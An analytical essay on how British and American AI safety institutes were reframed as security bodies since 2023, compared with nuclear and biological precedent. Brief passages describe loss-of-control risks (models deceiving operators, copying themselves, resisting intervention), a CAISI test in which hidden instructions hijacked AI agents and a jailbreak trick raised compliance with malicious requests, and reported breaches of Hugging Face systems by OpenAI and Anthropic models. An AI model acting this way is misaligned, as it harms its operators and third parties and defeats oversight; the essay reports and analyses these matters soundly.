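# The national-security reframing of AI safety since 2023, and what nuclear and biological precedent predicts

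## What the comparison with nuclear history claims

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Until 2023, most people working on it were in universities, companies and charities. Governments have since taken on a growing share of the work and increasingly describe it as a matter of national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States has renamed its institute twice, and officials speak of advanced AI as a race between states. Some observers recognise a pattern from nuclear physics after 1945 and microbiology after the anthrax letters of 2001.

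People who compare AI safety with nuclear history claim that when security institutions take over a scientific danger, they change which questions about it scientists research. The strongest form of the claim does not depend on censorship or bad faith. A security body exists to protect the state from enemies, so it pays for work on what enemies might do and holds back results they could use. Researchers go where there is money and access, and students follow them. After ten or twenty years, researchers know a great deal about some dangers and little about others, and officials may mistake the lack of findings for a lack of danger. The government could then be wrong about which danger is largest and no longer have the means to find out.

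### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists call the first part of this process securitization. The standard account comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A "securitizing actor", usually a politician or official with enough standing to command attention, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", the thing that needs protection. This is often the state, but it can be a culture or an ecosystem. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, quote the 1998 book's condition that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

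E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* uses the example of President François Hollande's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. Hollande told the French that their country was at war with an army of jihadists that threatened the whole world, and he announced border controls and a state of emergency, which Parliament extended within a week. Analysts who study the speech as securitization accept that the attacks happened and killed 130 people. They examine how a threat comes to justify particular measures, without judging whether it warrants them. Similarly, proving that governments have securitized AI would not prove that they exaggerate the danger.

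Scholars disagree about how to tell when an audience has consented, and about which audience counts. Balzacq and colleagues cite Tony Blair, who in 2003 won Parliament's formal approval for the invasion of Iraq without the public's moral support. They also describe research that drops the contrast between normal and exceptional politics and studies routine practices instead. This approach arguably fits AI better, since much of the change so far has come through mandates, budgets and the choice of who tests a model.

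The referent object, meaning whoever is presented as under threat, also matters. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Most of the technical texts presented humanity as under threat, which theorists call macrosecuritization. Government texts more often presented the nation as under threat, but they differed in how much they emphasised militarization and regulation. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, passages about militarization made up 10.67% of the coded material and passages about regulation 3.34%. The report also mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%.

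This looks like evidence that an institution's mandate shapes what it sees in AI, and the researchers interpret it that way. But the two documents were written in different years, under different presidencies and for different purposes. The researchers suggest that the administration's politics may explain part of the contrast, but they call the evidence on that inconclusive.

Securitization theory mostly concerns policy. The comparison with nuclear history extends the argument from policy to the research agenda, meaning the questions that a field's funders, institutions and researchers choose to work on. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, lists some of the means available to security establishments, which can classify information, restrict who takes part in a programme and, through classification, control how others understand the subject. Whether they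 have used these powers on AI research, and with what effect, is a separate question.

### Safety and security, misuse and loss of control

"Safety" and "security" overlap in ordinary speech, and Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drew the usual English distinction in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Safety means preventing harm from any source, including a faulty machine, whereas security implies an adversary. The Center wrote the piece in the week of the British renaming and warned against studying only deliberate misuse of AI, which it compared to worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is sound.

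Safety and security are harder to separate in practice. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), Chris Sestito, founder of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned that overly rigid definitions could backfire. He classed the protection of nuclear secrets as AI safety, though many people would call it security. Governments also use the words differently. Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped the language of official AI policy in the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and found "safety" tied to a different set of ideas in each. A change of name is therefore weak evidence unless we also know what the staff do under the new name.

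A more useful distinction is between misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, such as by launching a cyberattack or getting help with a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against the intentions of its developers and operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, classifies cyberattacks and weapons as "malicious use" and loss of control as a "malfunction", along with ordinary unreliability. It uses "loss of control" only for the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

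*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, cites that judgement and adds that people could cause a loss of control on purpose, by releasing a highly autonomous system, or that societies could drift into one as AI systems gradually gain economic and political influence. In most descriptions of the danger, though, a mistake is enough to cause it. This is awkward for a security institution because there may be no foreign state or criminal group to investigate, deter or arrest.

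### Nuclear physics after 1945 and microbiology after 2001

American scientists built the atomic bomb in secret, but they used physics that researchers had published freely in the preceding decades, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in control of the field and created a legal category, Restricted Data, that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Physics still prospered. *Neutrino Physics in Historical Context* (2019) calls the Cold War "a kind of Golden Age for nuclear and particle physics", when permanent readiness for war kept money and people flowing in. Scientists had less secure influence over how the money was used. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the commission's General Advisory Committee, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer,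 advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and President Truman overruled it in January 1950. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. That year thirty-eight members of the physics department at Illinois warned the commission that "scientists of ability and integrity" would hesitate to advise a government that punished unpopular views, according to *The Early Years of Condensed Matter Physics at Illinois* (2014). Governments did loosen some controls, releasing much reactor science at a conference in Geneva in 1955, and in 1958 the United States and Britain declassified their research on controlled fusion.

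The biological precedent began in September and October 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI later attributed the letters to a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Congress responded within weeks, and again in 2002, with laws on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regards as potential weapons. Laboratories had to register them, and staff who handled them had to pass security checks. Federal spending on biodefence research rose many times over within about two years, and in 2005 several hundred microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the government was favouring research on organisms that rarely made anyone ill. The government also set up an advisory board on dual-use research, whose results can serve both peaceful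 and harmful ends. Most biological findings still stayed public. The new rules mainly controlled materials and the people who handled them, whereas the nuclear laws had controlled knowledge.

### How AI researchers invited the comparison

Leading figures in AI offered the nuclear analogy themselves, so security officials did not have to impose it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote the proposal, which called for an international authority that could inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. They named nuclear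 energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies of the same kind. OpenAI had already called for such an agency at a US Senate hearing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that AI researchers needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives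 warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

In securitization theory, this was a claim about humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the sentence as macrosecuritization by threat because it names extinction as the danger and puts AI beside problems that have justified exceptional measures before. The signatories wanted AI to follow the part of nuclear history that concerns international control, but early efforts at that control went badly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts what happened to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which proposed that an international body control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. One study it reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American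 dominance.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, treats the history of the atomic bomb as a general warning. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, leading scientists called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognised, states had built their defences around the weapon. On this reading, a warning on behalf of humanity can draw governments' attention to a technology without persuading them to make protecting humanity their priority.

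National-security concerns can also lead states to show restraint. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and only afterwards negotiated the convention that bans them. By the same logic, a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft would also keep those models from terrorists. The outcome depends largely on whether officials are trying to avert a danger that other states share or to gain an advantage before those states do.

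### Five predictions

If the comparison holds for research, five things should follow.

1. Officials' claims about a race with a rival state will run ahead of the evidence for it. This would look wrong if their claims matched the best available assessments and softened when those assessments did.
2. Findings about the dangers of AI will move from public reports into secret ones. Steady publication by security institutions, including results that embarrass a government or a company, would tell against it.
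3. Research money will follow the threats that officials have named. The prediction fails if work on other dangers keeps or increases its share after the security frame arrives.
4. Scientists will lose authority over the research agenda to officials. A good counterexample would be a case in which the two disagreed about priorities and the scientists' view prevailed.
5. Risks without an adversary will suffer neglect. Loss of control is the obvious test, and sustained, well-funded work on it inside security institutions would be strong evidence against the prediction.

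All five claims are about change over time, so evidence from a single point in time cannot settle them. An institute that publishes little now may never have published much, and a budget weighted towards work on cyberattacks may reflect a real rise in such attacks.

Even if every prediction came true, two precedents could not establish a general law. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some of their authors acknowledge that the history happened only once, that the surviving record may be biased, and that nobody can rerun the 1940s without an Atomic Energy Commission to see what physicists would have studied. Adding microbiology helps less than it seems to, because both cases come mainly from the United States and both followed a sudden shock. A trait of American government or of reactions to disaster could therefore produce the same pattern. People also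 chose these cases knowing how they turned out. A field in which officials became alarmed but research continued much as before would be unlikely to have come to mind as a precedent.

The technologies also differ greatly. The American government built the bomb and owned the material for it, while private companies build the leading AI systems. AI also has thousands of purposes, while nuclear weapons have one. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts and warnings, and because we learn something by finding out why an old policy would fail in a new field. That defence works for the predictions only if the evidence shows the mechanism at work, and not just a likeness between the 2020s and the 1950s. Such evidence could be a grant programme that dropped a topic when its mandate changed, or a report that officials withheld.

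## How the mandates of the British and American institutes changed

When a government renames an institute, it may change only the words that describe it, or it may also give the institute new partners or new powers. The words are easy to change, although staff and job applicants notice them. Partners bring expertise and secret information, and their own ideas of what counts as a useful result. Powers, such as a right to demand test results or to stop a release, come closest to what securitization theorists mean by exceptional measures. In Britain and the United States, the words have changed a great deal since 2023, but most of the security partners arrived before the new names. Neither institute has gained the power to compel companies, and in January 2025 the American government gave up a compulsory power over AI developers that it had drawn from defence law.

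### Britain's taskforce and the institute of 2023

The British institute grew out of a plan for economic strength. In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The announcement was part of the Integrated Review Refresh, the government's strategy for defence, security and foreign policy. A month later ministers gave the taskforce £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* listed the aims as "sovereign" national capability, wide adoption in business and public services, and a competitive position in a "strategic technology". Ministers valued safety too, largely because the public and companies would not adopt systems they did not trust.

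By June the emphasis had moved to safety. In the weeks after the statement on extinction, the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair, and its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put "vital AI safety research" first among his duties. BusinessCloud reported that the taskforce's early advisory board drew members from national security as well as computer science, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

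On 2 November 2023, during the international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the new body took over only the safety research and evaluations. The technology department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building national capability. Different teams were now responsible for studying the technology's dangers and promoting it. The American Atomic Energy Commission had held both jobs until Congress split it in 1974, after years of complaints that its interest in promoting reactors made it less attentive to their safety.

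The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the task of making it less likely that sudden advances in AI would catch "the UK and humanity" unawares. It settled the question of scope in one sentence: "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It also gave a security reason for having a state institute at all, which was that some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The institute expected to begin with four kinds of evaluation:

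- Dual-use capabilities, meaning help that a model could give to people who want to commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or spread disinformation.
- Societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and effects on democracy.
- The strength of a system's safeguards, and how easily an attacker could break them or steal the model.
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

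The government listed misuse, bias and loss of control without ranking them. It also proposed a tool for finding bias in training data, and research on reducing filter bubbles, in which a personalised assistant shows people only what they already agree with.

### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that "AI Security Institute" reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on subjects such as AI-generated images of child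 sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research arm), the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

The government also said in the announcement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said in the same press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said that the institute had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle went further ten days later in a statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying that the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

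Kyle's statement is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts as one of four priorities. He may have been describing what the team mostly did, since an institute can list a subject as a priority and assign few staff to it. But he was wrong about the mandate, because the government had removed a subject that it had publicly assigned to the institute fifteen months earlier.

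Observers disagreed about the direction of the change. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, contrasted the new list with the original promise to explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, and called the renaming a significant departure. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate that added cyber threats and hostile uses of AI to the original safety work. The documents support Jackson's account better, because the 2023 paper already included cybercrime and weapons. In 2025 the government added ordinary crime, such as fraud, and removed bias.

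Of the arrangements Kyle (2025) listed in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, only the criminal misuse team was clearly new. He wrote that the institute would "continue to work closely" with colleagues across government, and he used the present tense to describe its collaboration with the defence laboratory on the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced models. The criminal misuse team is joint with the Home Office, which deals with offenders, victims and police forces, so it will naturally look for problems that involve them.

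#### The government's case and AI Now's objection

Kyle's letter contains the fullest defence of the change. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous eighteen months, and that other parts of his department were already dealing with bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge funded ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and the department's AI assurance work helped organisations adopt the technology responsibly. He added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone could download.

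There is a reasonable argument for this division of labour. According to the founding paper, the institute would concentrate on research that others could not or did not do. University researchers can study bias in a public model without a security clearance, but they cannot easily check whether it gives useful advice on nerve agents. The argument is weaker for unreleased models, because companies let the institute examine them and neither of the programmes that Kyle named was set up to do that. A government that wanted to know whether an unreleased model discriminated would have had no obvious body to ask.

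AI Now, an American research institute often critical of the industry, objected on different grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier models for defence. She argued that these models can endanger national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She feared that piecemeal scrutiny "under the banner of security" would lead to the systems being judged safe too early, and called for independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

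Khlaaf was therefore asking for better security work, not complaining that security had displaced safety. The announcement only partly supports her fear. The government said that the defence laboratory would help to assess the risks of frontier AI, which falls short of approving a model for military use. But in the same press release it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The institute tested Anthropic's models, among others. The Sovereign AI unit, another part of the technology department, had negotiated the agreement, so the separation of 2023 was still in place, though ministers were presenting both relationships as one policy.

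#### What happened to loss of control

The press release of 14 February did not mention loss of control. All its examples involved people with bad intentions, and Kyle promised to protect citizens from those who would turn AI against the country's institutions, "democratic values, and way of life". The referent object, securitization theory's term for what is under threat, had also narrowed from humanity to the UK and its allies. The founding paper referred to surprise to "the UK and humanity", whereas Kyle spoke of "our citizens – and those of our allies".

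Kyle returned to the omitted subject, loss of control, on 24 February. In both his letter and his statement to UK Parliament, he cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, and warned that dangers might come "from the models themselves". In the letter he listed this among future risks, after a long account of present ones. In the statement he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Loss of control had been one of four headings in 2023. The press release left it out, and Kyle then made it an explicit but lower-ranking duty. This is a mild form of the demotion that the nuclear comparison predicts, and it happened within ten days in documents from one department. A press officer's choice of examples could explain the omission, but not the order of priorities in the letter, which Kyle signed.

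The wording has since become more neutral. By late 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and said that it also developed and tested ways to reduce them. This description mentions no enemy and excludes no risk. When Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) praised her work on "AI safety and security", the same pair of words the founding paper had used. Read on their own, the documents of 2023 and 2026 show little sign of what changed between them.

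In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, but its testers still shared a department with the people whose job is to promote AI, as they had since 2023.

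### The American security turn before 2025

American policy on advanced AI drew on defence law from the start. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days before Britain launched its institute. Much of the order dealt with discrimination, jobs, privacy and consumer protection, but its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. Biden used the act's power to demand information from companies to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models do harm. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had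 then reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

The order called these systems "dual-use foundation models", borrowing a term from the control of weapons technology. It defined them as models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The Biden administration therefore listed loss of control among national security dangers in 2023. This counts against a simple version of the nuclear comparison, which holds that treating a technology as a security matter leaves out dangers that involve no enemy. The order also shows the limits of judging policy by its vocabulary, since Ulloa Ruiz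 and Bas Graells found very little language of militarization in it, yet its main power over AI companies came from a law for mobilising industry in war.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to do much of the testing that followed from the order. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. The institute's original aims were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies, universities and other groups into a consortium on responsible development, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release.

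Biden tied the institute more closely to the security agencies in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. The memorandum made the institute the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary testing, and told it to seek early access to at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They were also to assess whether it could carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models that could. The memorandum gave classified testing of cyber threats to the National Security Agency, and testing of nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

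Four weeks later the institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute chaired the taskforce, which brought together the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They planned joint work on nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Donald Trump had won the election two weeks before, but he did not take office until 20 January 2025. So the institute had assembled most of the security partners that people would later associate with its renaming while it still had "safety" in its name and served under a president who also wanted AI regulated for fairness.

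The security turn began under Biden, so the Trump administration alone does not explain it. A better explanation has to include what officials of both parties had in common, such as growing concern about what the models could do and a belief that only the security agencies had the secret knowledge needed to test it.

### From safety institute to CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting duty, on the day he returned to office, but the institute survived. In late May 2025 officials planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, keeping "AI Safety" in the name, and a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a place where someone could ask, "Is this a safe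 model?" He added that the government was "not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports.

A week later, on 3 June, the US Department of Commerce announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's former name. Security language appears throughout, but Lutnick did not use it as securitization theory would predict. He complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", in effect accusing his predecessors of exaggerating a threat to justify controls. In the same statement he promised that commercial AI would meet "our national security standards". He treated national security as a reason to test models but not to restrict the companies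 that built them.

The statement gave CAISI six functions, three of which concern other countries. The centre would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and track international competition. It would look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and it would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments while securing American dominance of technical standards. The other three functions were to write guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards, to make testing agreements with companies and lead unclassified evaluations, and to coordinate with other federal bodies.

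Some of this came from the Biden years. CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government repeated the one assigned in the 2024 memorandum. CAISI was also to lead unclassified evaluations, which fitted a division of labour in which the National Security Agency did the classified ones. The named partners were the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the intelligence community and the White House science office. Apart from the science office, this list is close to the membership of TRAINS, which also included the National Institutes of Health.

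The texts differ most in the risks they list. In 2024 the institute had orders to test for weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. In 2025 it was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, but "demonstrable" makes loss of control harder to include, since nobody can demonstrate the worst cases in advance. The 2025 statement mentions AI systems that behave in covert and malicious ways only in the sentence about adversaries' products. It no longer mentions the possibility that an American model might deceive its American operator, which Biden's order had included in a definition.

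Commentators drew opposite conclusions. Carvao (2025) read the one-letter change from AISI to CAISI as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The text partly supports both readings. The testing work and its security partners continued, but the stated reason for the testing had changed, and Carvao was right that officials choose such words deliberately.

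#### Testing Chinese models

CAISI soon acted on the part of its mandate that dealt with adversaries. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One experiment tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. CAISI staff hid malicious instructions in material the agents would come across in their work. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to obey as those running on the leading American models. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading four times as often as the American models did.

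The results on hijacking and malicious requests describe faults that would worry a user in any country, but the test of political narratives reveals more about the mandate. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan had told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risk, and had asked CAISI to study Chinese models for signs of party censorship. Officials had therefore begun to treat slanted or false output as a problem of foreign AI rather than of AI in general. The test would not cover an American model with a political slant.

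The centre has continued to carry out such evaluations. In late 2026 its website featured an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released for anyone to download in June 2026. Kyle gave the British institute a similar task, but he told it to test models from every country and named no adversary.

#### The agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release and do related research. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's AI plan and Lutnick's directions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* calls this a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. But it notes that CAISI had kept testing models, although many had expected it to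 switch to promoting AI.

The agreements gave the centre more access to companies but did not change its mandate. Chris Fall, the centre's director, said that rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI "and its national security implications". A month later Trump went further with Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to review frontier models before release.

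### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs the executive branch to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Crowell &amp; Moring, says that agencies do not have to rewrite older documents. The official reason for the change, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, is that government language should reflect "the limitless opportunities" that the technologies create for Americans.

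The order defines super intelligence as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, not as a new class of dangerous system, and asks officials to propose a new definition within 60 days, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. The existing legal definition is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, and many of their arguments about loss of control concern that case. In federal documents, the word no longer distinguishes that hypothetical AI from a film recommender. Officials who want to commission research on it will need another name for it, though nothing suggests that the administration meant to hamper such research.

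CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name. The mandate barely changed and gained no new tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the six functions of June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI", which makes some of the wording odd, such as the duty to assess "the state of international SI competition". The only other change is that NIST "staff" now do the work previously assigned to the Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of the agency.

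The centre's management was undergoing a bigger change. According to CNA's summary of a report in The Information, Lutnick had invited the White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director about six months earlier to help run the centre, and three of its senior officials were about to move to the White House.

The centre took up new problems even though the text was unchanged. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported similar breaches by versions of Claude, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. That autumn NIST announced a CAISSI publication on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. A harmful act by an American model had become a demonstrable risk, so the 2025 wording could cover loss of control, but only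 after an incident had occurred.

### The international network also dropped "safety"

The two institutes belong to a group that has also changed its name. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, the day after the announcement of TRAINS. In its founding statement (2024), the members promised joint work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, which meant involving countries at all levels of development. They presented AI safety as the network's overall purpose and referred to benefits to "all of humanity".

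After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group kept the same members but changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate it, and attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement discussed trust, adoption and the science of measurement, and mentioned safety only in the network's old name.

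The network dropped "safety" from its name but did not replace it with "security". One likely reason is diplomatic, though no government has said so. By then the American member had removed "safety" from its own title and the British one had replaced it, while others had kept it, but all could agree that their work involved measurement. The neutral name let the United States stay in a group it had helped to found, without keeping a word it no longer used.

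Other members of the network did not follow Britain and the United States in dropping the word "safety". The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that Singapore and Canada still had AI safety institutes in July 2026. France's body has "security" in its English name, but the French *sécurité* covers both safety and security, much like the Chinese *ānquán*. The British and American governments chose to drop the word, and the work did not require it, since Canadian and Singaporean researchers wrote about the same evaluation problems for the same network under the old name.

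### Neither institute gained new powers

Britain's institute still cannot make a company hand over a model. Its 2023 founding paper said the institute was not a regulator and would take no part in decisions about release. According to Jackson, Kyle told technology executives after the 2024 election that a forthcoming AI bill would make the institute an "arm's length government body", which would have given it more independence from ministers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the bill had not appeared by September 2026.

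The risk of relying on goodwill became clear that month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to press reports summarised in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing of the latest models was under way, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts differ on how much access the institute had lost in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the United States, but British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

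In the same speech, Narayan brought loss of control into security policy. Under the plans, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to contain incidents caused by AI agents, and the government would amend a cyber security bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The plans went against the prediction that security bodies neglect dangers without an adversary, but they were still only a statement of intent. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

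The American record is more surprising under securitization theory, which would expect stronger security language to bring stronger measures. The government could require developers to report on their models while its institute had "safety" in its name, but it lost that power before the institute became CAISI. Since then it has relied on agreements. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 commits them to internal controls and outside audits without making either a legal duty. According to Crowell & Moring, the accord says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time".

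A government can get more from companies than it has the formal power to demand. If the reports about the British testers are right, the White House kept new models from an allied institute without using a statute, by asking two companies to withhold them. Companies that hope for government contracts and light regulation have reason to agree to such requests. The American state may therefore have more influence over who studies frontier models than CAISI's mandate suggests, and it exercises that influence outside CAISI.

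## The argument that superintelligence is a race between states

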